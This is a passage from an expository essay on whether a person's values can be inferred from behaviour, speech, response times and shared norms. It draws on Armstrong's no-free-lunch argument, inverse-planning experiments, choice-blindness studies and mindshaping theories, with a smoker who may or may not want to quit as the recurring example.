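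There is no agreement on why people would use the same machinery for themselves and others. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* offers an explanation that it describes as speculative. On this account, a brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns to predict rewards from its internal representations. It represents another person's pain much like its own because keeping two copies of every concept would be wasteful, so some of the predicted reward or punishment carries over. *Against empathy-by-default* objects that eating tofu is clearly different from watching a friend eat it, since only eating it leads to the taste and a full stomach. On that account, shared responses need a separate evolved mechanism. Armstrong's near-equalities could hold under either account, provided that nearly everyone ends up with the same machinery.

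### Observers in a scanner

Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) looked for this kind of inference directly in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. They scanned 43 people watching two players choose between slot machines. Each machine gave out three foods in different, hidden proportions. The participants had already learned what the players liked to eat, and one player's tastes were the reverse of their own. The participants saw which machine the player chose but never which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that one of these choices would determine what they got to eat.

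Participants found the best machine for themselves about as often after watching the player with opposite tastes as after watching the one with similar tastes, though they made more mistakes among the other machines. A model in which participants inferred what each machine contained fitted their choices better than models in which they imitated the player, including one in which they could do the opposite when tastes differed. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, varied with the value of each choice to the player, even when the participant would have hated the food.

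People can evidently take someone else's point of view and reason backwards from their choices. But the participants knew the players' preferences and had to infer what was in the machines, while the smoker's friends know what is in a cigarette and have to infer the preferences. Also, although the participants believed they were watching real people, the players were computer programs that followed a version of the noisy-choice rule and weren't subject to temptation or self-deception.

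A brain scan also cannot show that an attribution is correct. It might reveal that a friend's brain represents the cigarette as something the smoker wants, but it could look the same if the smoker didn't want it. Collette and colleagues could check their participants' answers only because they had set the machines' contents themselves. They also point out that their model searches for contents that explain the player's choices well enough, and may not find the true ones.

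### What a stranger wants

People also seem to share strong expectations about what others value. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has never seen the cousin near a scorpion. He infers the preference from others that he has good reason to expect, such as a wish to stay healthy. His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

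V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

Here r(*o*) is what the outcome *o* is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much *o* changes the value they can expect from another outcome *x*, given what they believe. Suppose a sting is worth −50 to the cousin, who believes the chance of being stung is 20% if there is a scorpion in the room and zero otherwise. The scorpion's impact is 0.2 × −50 = −10. If the scorpion has no value to the cousin for its own sake, its total value is −10. If the cousin collects scorpions and values having one at 15, the total is 5.

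The inference works in both directions. In another of De Font-Reaulx's examples, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An observer can conclude that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. De Font-Reaulx warns that a standard IRL system might instead treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself, and would then learn nothing about her attitude to the flu. A system that modeled how her values support one another could use a few of them to infer what she would value in many new situations, including catastrophes that nobody has faced.

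Prior knowledge of someone's values can also expose a mistake. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies from the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to think he picked up the wrong tin.

These inferences still need a starting point. Reversing the sign of every r in the formula reverses every V, so a cousin who loved pain and injury would consistently want the scorpion. The values support one another equally well in both versions, so an observer needs a strong prior about the most basic ones. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. If nearly everyone's reasons end in about the same basic values, a stranger's preferences are easy to guess.

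People's values are easy to guess when it comes to scorpions, because few people get anything out of having one. The value of a cigarette varies much more from smoker to smoker. A friend may be certain that a smoker values her health and knows what smoking does to it, and still not know whether, for her, the pleasure outweighs the harm. The formula also assumes that the smoker connects her values rationally, which is part of what the friend wanted to find out. De Font-Reaulx ends with a person who values smoking only because she wrongly believes it is almost harmless. He leaves open whether a machine should help her smoke or act on what she would want if she knew how harmful it was.

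### The comparison with vision

Vision has a similar gap between data and conclusion. A round white patch on the retina could come from a saucer on the table, a dinner plate across the room, or countless other objects. People still see a saucer because their visual system uses expectations about sizes, surfaces and lighting. So people can answer questions that the data alone leave open, and they can do so using good priors that they couldn't put into words.

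The two cases differ in how people can check their conclusions. Someone who doubts that the object is a saucer can pick it up, or walk towards it and watch how fast the patch grows. Either test will soon rule out the saucer or the plate. Infants who misjudge distances grasp at air, so experience can correct their expectations. Walking around the table resolves the same kind of ambiguity as moving the walls of Amin and Singh's maze. But rival decompositions of the smoker's behaviour give the same predictions in every situation. If a friend hides her cigarettes and she shouts at him, one observer will hear a craving and another a reasonable complaint.

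Asking the smoker what she wants is most like picking up the saucer. She has evidence that her friends lack, so her agreement gives their conclusion some support. But she interprets that evidence with the same type of machinery they use to interpret her. Sight and touch tend to fail for different reasons, so we can use each to check the other, whereas a systematic fault in human self-assessment could mislead both the smoker and her friends.

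### Whether good predictions vouch for the values

Armstrong's imagined critic also appealed to prediction. A friend who thinks that the smoker wants to quit expects her to throw her cigarettes away next Sunday, and she does. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong argues that this proves less than it seems to, because people's goals, the goals they believe they have on reflection, and their expectations about how others will act on goals all evolved together. Using people's understanding of their own goals for prediction was apparently easier to evolve than separate processes for goals and predictions. The empathy module's estimates lead to good predictions because the prediction module evolved to use them. Armstrong takes this to be a fact about the observers, and regards attributing preferences as a stance that people adopt towards each other.

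An imaginary species could have an empathy module that reverses the sign of every value and a prediction module that expects everyone to work against their own values. Its members would believe the negated explanation of the smoker's behaviour, but they would still predict the next clear-out correctly. They would agree with one another, and each would explain its own behaviour in the same way. Natural selection could not remove these modules on the basis of poor predictions, because the species would predict behaviour as well as humans do.

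A defender of shared machinery can reply that people use their estimates for more than prediction, such as comforting children, trading, and giving presents. Members of the reversed species who tried to give others what they "wanted" would bring them pain and spoiled food, and would get little in return. If they also reversed their helping, they would behave exactly like humans, and might just be using the word "want" for what humans call dislike. So selection for cooperation gives some reason to expect that human estimates are not reversed. But it doesn't settle subtler cases, such as the smoker, who may accept a cigarette from one friend on Friday and thank another on Sunday for refusing her one.

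There is also a reply based on the last term in Armstrong's near-equality, people's assessment of themselves from the inside. Human brains may contain goals that cause behaviour and that people can partly detect in themselves. Observers' estimates could then match goals that exist whether or not anyone is watching, and shared evolution would explain the match. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what behaviour can establish. But the reply works only if people detect these goals when they assess themselves, rather than make up plausible ones, and experiments would have to test that. It also requires another normative assumption, that the goals count as the person's values. The co-evolution objection therefore removes one argument for trusting people's judgements of each other, but it does not show that those judgements are wrong.

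### Where the modules stop working

Armstrong accepts that relying on these modules has problems. They differ somewhat between people and cultures, as the study of Americans and Indians suggests, and they work well only in typical situations. He interprets "typical" broadly. He counts the universe of *Star Trek* as more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight variations on modern humans, while people in seventh-century China thought about society and hierarchy in ways he calls very alien. Even those people are typical compared with the full range of possible minds. He expects human empathy to start failing with people who have modified themselves arbitrarily, with AIs, and with mergers of the two.

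Armstrong also argues in the 2019 post that a machine has no such module. People find "Thor is angry" a simple explanation of thunder because they already know what anger is. Spelled out for an agent that doesn't, the explanation is far more complex than electromagnetism. Human judgements about biases and preferences may be equally complex for a machine. Armstrong thinks that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that everyone is fully rational, without being wrong about any fact.

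Programmers can pass on some of their own judgements without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a team that builds a clickbait detector by collecting examples, training a neural network on them and adjusting it until the results look right. At each step the programmers use their sense of which articles people click on without really wanting to read them. He has no objection to this where most people would agree with the programmers' judgements. But the network learns from their verdicts on familiar articles, and he expects it to do badly on new kinds. For the same reason, he thinks people can generally trust their instincts about each other, but that his negative result matters more for a powerful AI, which could change the world so much that few situations would be typical.

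## The view that people have better evidence than behaviour

The smoker's friends know more than when she smokes. They have heard her say "I wish I could stop" and watched her hesitate over an open packet, chew gum through a long dinner and look miserable the morning after a party. In Theorem 1, a planner and a reward function only have to reproduce her policy, but this evidence seems directly relevant to which parts of that policy are mistakes. The survey finding that about two-thirds of American smokers want to quit also came from asking them.

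A participant in the exchange between Kokotajlo and Armstrong argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. They had looked for decompositions that fit a person's policy, but an observer wants one that fits everything people have seen and heard, including remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television". Someone who says this has described her own decomposition, in which she values exercise but fails to do it. If she adds that her reward function is certainly not empty, she seems to have ruled out the indifferent planner as well.

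The same participant thought preferences differ from physics in this respect, because physicists have no testimony about whether nature's complexity lies in the laws or in the initial conditions. The participant accepted that, given the theorem, an observer could not separate values from rationality in a mind picked at random from all possible minds. With an alien from our own universe, though, the observer could consider how its species had probably evolved and what it seemed to say about its values. Even then, the participant expected the method to work only in situations similar to those already observed.

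### A statement is another act

Armstrong replied that a claim about one's values is a speech act, and that an observer has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. He thought any evidence in the world needs some assumption to link it to facts about preferences.

The formal version of this reply is short. Armstrong and Mindermann place no limit on what counts as an action, provided that the set of actions is finite. Let *A* be the smoker's ordinary actions and *U* every sentence of up to fifty words, with silence included. In each state she now picks one of each:

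π⁺ : *S* → *A* × *U*

A state can contain her whole history, so π⁺ covers what she would tell a doctor, a friend after two drinks, or a stranger who has already asked her twice. Theorem 1 still applies, so for every reward function on these larger actions, some planner turns it into π⁺. Even an observer who knew everything she would ever say could therefore not rule out any reward function.

Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette and says she wishes she could stop. If she is sincere, she values her health, gives in when a cigarette is within reach, and describes her values accurately. A friend who believes this might hide the packet.

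She may instead enjoy both smoking and being on good terms with people who disapprove of it. Saying the sentence has no downside for her and gains her some sympathy, so a competent planner would both smoke and say it. In that case, the friend who hides the packet is taking away something she wants.

The negated explanation also fits what she says. On that account, she wants to be ill and works against her own wishes, in speech as well as in action. The negated planner names whatever her reward function ranks lowest, rather than highest as the sincere planner does, so she says she wants to stop smoking because she wants to continue. The indifferent planner produces her protest that her reward function is not empty along with the rest of her policy, so her making it does not show that it is true.

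Her friends might test her honesty by checking what she says. If she says that the shop is shut, they can walk there and look, and after a hundred such checks they would trust her about shops. But she would have the same perfect record under the negated explanation, which reverses only what she says about her values. Simplicity is no more reliable a guide here than it was for her behaviour alone, even though it may seem simpler to suppose that she is truthful about everything than to suppose one exception.

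Looking inside a person's head would raise a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe he has the better hand because he seems so confident, and hope to flatter him by losing.

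Suppose that Alice runs on a program that others can read. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Reading the program would settle what she wants only if the variable called "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Words need interpreting too. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that an interpreter has to work out what people mean together with what they believe and want.

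### How much a weak assumption buys

The friends therefore need a premise that connects what the smoker says with what she values, but the premise can be quite weak. Let *s* be the probability that she knows what she wants and says so, and *r* the probability that she says the reverse. Otherwise her words have nothing to do with her values, and she says that she wishes she could stop with probability *d*, perhaps because people expect it of her. Then:

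P(says it | wants to quit) = *s* + (1 − *s* − *r*) × *d*

P(says it | wants to smoke) = *r* + (1 − *s* − *r*) × *d*

The statement is evidence that she wants to quit whenever *s* is larger than *r*. If *s* is 0.3, *r* is zero and *d* is 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and a friend who thought it 50% likely that she wants to quit now thinks it 65% likely. He believes she reports her own mind less than a third of the time, but he still learns something from her statement that he could not learn from her smoking once he allowed for temptation.

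Hearing the statement again may add little. Suppose that if she isn't reporting her own mind, she says it every time the subject comes up. The friend is then 59% confident after the first hearing and still 59% confident after the twentieth. He would learn more from finding nicotine patches she had hidden from everyone, since she couldn't have been using them to impress anybody. But even the patches aren't evidence against the negated explanation, so he still needs the premise that people don't systematically work against their own values.

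People may not have to write out such premises one by one. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts, as a language model might from training on human speech, could need only a brief instruction, such as to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come much closer than other approaches.

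### Models that combine speech and action

Cognitive scientists have built a premise of this kind into working models. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied scenes in which a human player and a robot helper cross a small maze so that the player can collect one of four coloured gems. Locked doors stand in the way, each of which opens only with a key of its own colour. The player may ask the robot for help at the start. An observer who hears the request and watches the moves computes:

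P(goal | request, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(request | plan for goal) × P(actions | plan for goal)

The last factor comes from noisy rationality, as before. The middle factor treats speech in a similar way. For each gem, the model finds the best plan and picks out the robot's important steps, such as handing over a key. It then uses a language model, GPT-3, to estimate how likely someone who wanted those steps done would be to make the request.

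In one maze, the player can reach the green gem without help. The red gem is closer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to a blue door. If the player asks the robot to unlock the blue door, she probably wants the yellow or blue gem, since she would have no reason to ask for help if she wanted the green one.

Ying and colleagues recruited 120 people to watch such scenes and showed the requests to only half of them. Before anyone in the scene moved, people who had read the request gave the true goal an average probability of 51%, while the others gave it 23%, which is about chance. By the end, both groups were above 90%. People who read the requests also agreed more closely with one another. The model's estimates correlated with those readers' estimates at 0.965, compared with 0.87 for a version that ignored the requests.

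The observers did well partly because the researchers had chosen the goals and written requests to suit them. Every player was sincere and knew which gem she wanted. Ying and colleagues call their model of speech overly rational, because real speakers leave out steps or describe inferior plans. They also noticed that the model's inferences could get worse if a player stood idle for a few extra turns. A request for a key reveals a plan, but the smoker's friends want to know whether her plans or her lapses reflect her values.

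Failed actions can also be informative. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled agents that revise their plans as they go, and inferred each agent's goal together with its planning. Their method was better than Bayesian IRL methods at recovering goals from sequences that included failure and backtracking. An observer who sees someone walk into a dead end and turn back can attribute the detour to limited planning without changing their view of the person's goal.

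This works only if the observer knows what kind of limited planner to expect. Many models of this family use the noisy-choice rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges that this rule does not cover systematic errors, and the smoker's lapses may be errors of that kind.

### What hesitation reveals

Response time is perhaps the cleanest kind of extra evidence, because it is easy to measure and it is well established that people take longer when a decision is close. They are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and quicker to choose between colours when they like one much more than the other.

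Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model. Someone choosing between options *a* and *b* accumulates noisy evidence, *x*, about which is better. She chooses *a* if the total reaches a threshold θ, and *b* if it reaches −θ:

d*x* = μ d*t* + σ d*W*, where μ = *k* × (*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ)

The drift, μ, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It depends on the difference in value between the options and on her sensitivity to such differences, *k*. The term σ d*W* is random fluctuation. When the options are nearly equal in value, the drift is close to zero, so the total can take a long time to reach either threshold.

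This helps with the tea drinker, who makes tea on 73% of mornings. She may have a slight preference and choose carefully, or a strong one and choose carelessly. With σ = 1, the 73% fixes only the product of drift and threshold, at about 0.5. Her average decision takes about 23 units of time if the drift is 0.1 and the threshold is 5, but about 0.23 if the drift is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A housemate with a watch could easily tell these two accounts apart, as long as *k* is the same in both. But timing can't rule out the third account, in which she prefers coffee and tends to pick the worse drink, because a negative *k* gives the same drift towards tea and so the same times.

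Economists meet a related problem when someone's choices vary. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's *Time Will Tell* (2018, published in 2021) starts from the known result that a person's choices reveal nothing about her preferences without assumptions about the noise in those choices. In one example, a person can take 1 unit of money for certain or a one-in-twenty chance of 20 units. Her attitude to risk varies, and she takes the certain unit 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the noise is symmetric concludes that she prefers the certain unit. But she sometimes favours the gamble strongly, so on average she values it slightly more.

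Response times can prevent this mistake. Suppose she picks *x* over *y* with probability *p*. Let *F*ₓ(*t*) be the proportion of her choices of *x* that she makes within time *t*, and *F*ᵧ(*t*) the same for *y*. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she values *x* at least as much as *y* if, for every *t*,

(1 − *p*) × *F*ᵧ(*t*) ≤ *p* × *F*ₓ(*t*)

In other words, whatever time limit the observer sets, she picks *x* within it at least as often as *y*. The observer worries that a few strong preferences for *y* might outweigh many weak ones for *x*. Strong preferences produce fast choices, so *y* would then be ahead at short time limits. In the example, her fastest choices are all for the gamble, so the test is inconclusive, whereas the analyst reached the wrong conclusion. The test finds the right preference whenever the choices come from a drift-diffusion model, or from any model with symmetric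 noise in which larger differences in value produce faster choices.

Stronger assumptions about the noise allow stronger conclusions:

| Data | Assumption about the noise | What the observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | It averages to zero | Nothing about preferences |
| Choices | It is also symmetric | Which of two options she prefers |
| Choices and times | It averages to zero | Often, which of two options she prefers |
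| Choices and times | It is also symmetric | Sometimes, her preference between two options that she has only compared with a third |
| Choices and times | It is symmetric, with the same shape for every pair | How often she would choose each of those two options |

The results that use decision times also assume that she decides faster when the options differ more in value. Every row assumes that she takes whichever option she values more at that moment.

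That last assumption describes a planner, and it rules out temptation. If the smoker usually lights up, and does so the instant she sees a packet, she passes the test for preferring to smoke. Because the noise is assumed to average zero, a craving that reliably pushes her towards cigarettes counts as part of their value to her. An observer could also treat response times as part of the policy, as with utterances, so that "light up after two seconds" becomes a single action. The same times would then fit a planner that chooses the worse option, and chooses it faster the worse it is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation, blood pressure and brain activity might also carry information about preferences, but each would need a similar assumption to connect it to value.

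People do use the time a choice takes when they infer each other's preferences. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 415 people who watched videos of someone choosing between items in two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. The viewers rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second. About one in ten viewers ignored the timing and always gave the maximum rating.

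In a second experiment, 478 people saw someone choose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. The choices alone don't show whether the person prefers B or C, but the slower choice suggests that C came closer to A. Participants slightly favoured C, at 58 on a scale where 50 meant even odds. When the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants favoured B more clearly, at about 65, although the drift-diffusion model predicted no difference between the two cases. When the choices alone showed which option the person preferred, participants gave ratings of 72 to 75.

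Viewers also considered whether the person was feeling careful or careless. A fast choice is stronger evidence of a preference when the person is careful, because a careless person may just be in a hurry. In that experiment, 44% of participants failed attention checks that were meant to decide who would be excluded. Gates and colleagues kept everyone in, and found similar results when they applied the planned exclusions.

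These experiments show how people interpret timing, but not whether they interpret it correctly, because the person in the videos was choosing on a schedule. In another study, summarised in Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others*, participants were asked to learn the preferences of "dictators", players who decide alone how to divide money with someone else. They managed this even when they saw only the options and the decision times, though they predicted best when they also saw the decisions.

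The smoker's behaviour is harder for her friends to interpret when she holds a cigarette for ten minutes before lighting it. On the drift-diffusion model, smoking and abstaining must be worth almost the same to her. Her friends are more likely to see a conflict between a strong craving and a strong resolve not to smoke. The drift depends only on the difference between the two values, so the model predicts that someone who is badly torn would take as long to decide as someone who hardly cares.

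### How well people know their own minds

The smoker's statement was useful because her friends assumed she knew what she wanted, at least some of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason for caution about this assumption, citing research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

The best-known evidence comes from *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), in which the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

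Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to only about a quarter. The others explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features that their original choice lacked, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall's group named the effect choice blindness.

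The group later found the same effect with other materials. In a supermarket experiment published in 2010, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose their favourite. When they went to sample it again, the researchers secretly gave them the other one, using a jar with a hidden second compartment. Shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 study, the researchers secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversals.

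These results show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choices. The results are weaker evidence about the smoker's wish to quit, which she has had years to notice, than about her explanation of why she lit a particular cigarette. In the earlier formula, choice blindness is a reason to lower *s*, the probability that she knows what she wants and says so. It doesn't suggest that *r* is larger than *s*, because the participants were misled about what they had chosen and did not systematically report the opposite of their tastes. Her statement is still evidence that she wants to quit, but her friends should give it less weight.

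Choice blindness also makes it harder to treat the smoker's agreement with her friends as evidence that they are right. In a 2014 study by the same group, people who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. If her friends keep telling the smoker that she wants to quit, she may come to believe them and even to want it, even if they were wrong at first.

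## The view that norms and scripts make people easy to read

If the smoker's friends can change what she wants by telling her what she wants, it is hard to treat their judgements of her as neutral observation. Some philosophers and psychologists think this kind of influence is a large part of why people can read each other's minds. On their view, people spend their lives training one another to have minds that are easy to read.

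This training is called mindshaping, a term the philosopher Matteo Mameli introduced in 2001. Zawidzki and Tison (2025), in *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, credit it with the human ability to cooperate with strangers on large, long-term projects. The usual explanation is that humans are unusually good at inferring each other's thoughts. Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, doubts this for a reason close to Theorem 1. Behaviour depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires, so any finite record of it fits infinitely many sets of thoughts. But people copy each other in fine detail, teach their children, enforce norms, and try to live up to the stories they tell about themselves. As a result, they find the same facts relevant and the same outcomes desirable, so an observer with a similar upbringing can ignore most of the interpretations that the behaviour allows. Armstrong's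 account relies instead on evolution having given people similar machinery.

### Learning to be readable

In *Mind-making practices*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer (2015) explains her "regulative view" by comparing learning to read people with learning chess. A beginner learns the rules and strategies, then practises while better players correct her. As she improves, she also begins to see what other players are trying to do, which someone who has never played cannot. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she corrects him instead of trying to work out what rules he is following.

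McGeer thinks that people learn to understand each other in much the same way. The norms here concern what to believe on the evidence, what to want, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires. People who break them have to explain themselves. A friend who has heard the smoker say she wants to quit, and then sees her light up, will probably say "I thought you were giving up" rather than quietly conclude that she wanted to smoke all along.

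The regulative view also distinguishes someone's values from her other desires. For McGeer, values are desires that people think they ought to have and try to regulate themselves by, even when other desires are stronger. The smoker's wish to be healthy is one of her values because she approves of it and throws away her cigarettes to act on it, while her craving is only a desire. This is a normative assumption, and it has some uncomfortable results. McGeer accepts that shared norms, such as those about gender, can be unjust. If a woman tries to suppress her wish for a promotion because her family taught her that ambition is unbecoming, her modesty would count as a value and her ambition would not.

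McGeer also thinks that someone who says what she wants is partly making up her mind, not just giving evidence about herself. She takes on the job of matching her actions to her words, and if she fails, she needs to change what she does rather than observe herself more accurately. A smoker who says "I wish I could stop" is therefore partly making a commitment, and her friends can hold her to it.

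### Stories and scripts

Children also have to learn how reasons work. The philosopher Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis is that they learn this from stories about people who act for reasons. As Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) explain in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, these stories state what the characters believe and want, and show how these beliefs and desires combine to explain and justify what the characters do. A child who hears *Little Red Riding Hood* learns that the girl goes up to the bed because she thinks the wolf is her grandmother. Because the story supplies both her values and her mistake, the child doesn't have to work out whether she approached the wolf by mistake or because she wanted to.

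A script is a culturally shared expectation of what people do, and why, in a familiar situation. The best-known example, from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's work in the 1970s, is the restaurant, where people sit down, order, eat, pay and leave. A waiter can serve someone he has never met because they both know the script. If a diner leaves without paying, the waiter will quickly think of a few explanations. She may have forgotten, thought her companion had paid, been called away by an emergency, objected to the food, or meant to steal the meal.

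Each explanation roughly separates values from rationality. The thief plans competently and cares little about the owner, while the forgetful diner wants to pay but fails to. The waiter can also check these explanations, because a forgetful diner may come back when she remembers. He doesn't consider that she might be indifferent to everything, or that she might have wanted to pay and worked against her own wishes.

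In *Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind*, Andrews (2009) argues that people developed the ability to attribute beliefs and desires in order to explain behaviour that breaks norms. People don't usually ask why a diner paid, and they can usually predict ordinary behaviour from someone's past behaviour, from stereotypes, or from what they would do themselves. When a normally calm colleague starts shouting obscenities at a girl in the street, these methods don't help much, so people have to ask about his reasons, which may also excuse him.

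### How norms narrow the possibilities

Norms narrow both the policies that people follow and the decompositions that others consider. For an observer who knows someone's whole policy, Bayes' rule gives

P(*p*, *R* | π) ∝ P(*p*, *R*) × 1[*p*(*R*) = π]

The last factor is 1 if the planner and reward function produce the policy, and 0 otherwise. Observing the policy rules out the pairs that score 0, but the degenerate and negated explanations all score 1. Only the prior, P(*p*, *R*), can make them improbable, and on this view people get much of their prior from their upbringing.

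Making behaviour more uniform does not separate values from rationality. If every diner followed the same policy, a waiter could predict all of them perfectly, but by Theorem 1 their behaviour would still be compatible with any reward function. A shared list of explanations does separate the two, but the list could be wrong. Defenders of the view can reply that the list tends to become true, because people come to act on their stated reasons when others hold them to those reasons.

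Some evidence supports this. In *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, Peters describes a 1975 experiment in which adults repeatedly told some children that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. The children told they were tidy littered much less, and the change lasted. Those told they ought to be tidy improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as a control group.

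The experiments with swapped photographs suggest the same thing. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that people chose the same face again 93% of the time if they had received the photograph they chose, but only 57% of the time after a swap. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, false feedback on people's answers changed their political views, and the change was still present about a week later. It was greatest in those who were free to invent reasons for the answers they had not given. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found lasting changes in two further experiments, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*.

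But litter and strangers' faces matter much less to most people than cigarettes do to a smoker. Peters cites a large review which found that self-fulfilling expectations have real effects, but that these are often moderate and short-lived. In another study, the effects tended to occur only when the observer was certain and the other person was unsure of herself. So friends who confidently tell an undecided smoker that she wants to quit may make it true, but they will probably have less effect on one who has made up her mind.

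Peters also uses the littering experiment to argue against McGeer and Zawidzki, who treat shaping minds as more basic than reading them. Telling children "you are tidy" probably works better than telling them "you ought to be tidy" because it sounds like something the adult already believes. If so, it works only because the child can tell, at least roughly, what the adult thinks. Peters concludes that shaping and reading minds depend on each other.

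### Agreeing on an interpretation

Apperly and colleagues propose a different standard for reading minds well, which is that in practice a good interpretation is one that others, including the person being interpreted, would accept as plausible and appropriate. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. An observer might treat one of these preferences as a mistake, but rationality doesn't determine which one. The researchers argue that observers settle such questions partly by practical considerations, including what the people around them would say. They call this asynchronous coordination because people who have learned what others find plausible can apply that knowledge on their own.

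They compare interpreting someone to choosing a present. Bruno, a secretary, has to buy one for his head of department, Tulip, on behalf of her staff. Past experience brings a few ideas to mind, and he chooses opera tickets. He is confident that she would have liked a wine-tasting class more, but drawing attention to her taste for alcohol could be awkward in their office. The example also suggests a problem with their standard. Bruno passed over the present he thought Tulip would like more because it was less appropriate, and an observer who chooses the most appropriate interpretation of someone could similarly pass over the true one.

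If shared norms help people read each other, people should be better at reading those whose background is like their own. Apperly and colleagues tested this with 2,612 adolescents and adults, using stories that young adults had written about social situations that mattered to them. The writers had decided the correct interpretations themselves. Readers did better when they resembled the writer in demographic characteristics and in traits associated with conditions such as autism. The best readers depended least on this resemblance, which suggests that people can learn to apply norms other than their own. But similar people may also have similar minds, so simulation could explain the advantage instead of norms.

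### What has to come before culture

These accounts differ on how much of the ability is innate. McGeer thinks that any animal with flexible behaviour must roughly follow some norms of rationality to survive. A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog follows such norms without knowing that they exist, whereas people can discuss them and correct each other. In *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki (2013) adds an inherited motivation to shape minds, together with simple mindreading abilities that humans share with other species. Apperly and colleagues are neutral about whether concepts such as belief are innate.

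The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2022), she proposes that humans inherit general processes, which serve many purposes in many species, and that children build mechanisms specialised for learning and enforcing norms through social interaction. Many researchers think that humans inherit the specialised mechanisms too, because every society has norms and three-year-olds will protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult. Heyes replies that it isn't clear why such facts should require inherited mechanisms of this kind. She has also argued, with the neuroscientist Chris Frith, that children learn from other people how to read minds, much as they learn to read print.

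Even on Heyes's account, children cannot learn everything they need from culture. A child who learns the restaurant script by watching people eat and pay has the same kind of evidence as the smoker's friends. She can also listen to adults explain themselves, but she has to interpret what they say. Like the imaginary species that reversed every value, she could learn every script and still have everyone's values backwards. She needs an assumption that rules this out, and she cannot learn it from the scripts.

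Zawidzki regards a related problem as the main challenge to mindshaping. If people need shaping before they can read each other reliably, it is unclear how they know what shape others expect. Part of the answer may be that imitation and correction can begin without much understanding of minds. Andrews notes that in some chimpanzee communities the hunter who did most to catch a monkey gets the largest share of the meat, although there is no evidence that chimpanzees explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires. The psychologist Ildikó Király, in the same *Mindshaping* symposium as Apperly and Fernández Castro (2026), asks whether imitation and teaching can support subtle cooperation among young children without at least a simple theory of mind. Even if they can, imitation gives a child a policy without settling which values lie behind it.

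The missing assumption could be quite small. A child might start by assuming that people usually try to get what they want, and that someone who reaches for food feels roughly as she does when she reaches for it. She would also have to assume that what adults say about reasons is right more often than it is the opposite of the truth. One statement from the smoker raised her friend's confidence only from 50% to 65%, but ten independent, equally informative statements would raise a child's from 50% to 99.8%.

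However, adults who grew up with the same scripts do not interpret people independently, so the tenth adult's interpretation adds little evidence to the first's. A small starting assumption may therefore be enough for a child to learn how her culture interprets people, but not to show whether those interpretations are correct. The assumption may also be small only for someone who already knows what wanting is, as Armstrong argued about anger.

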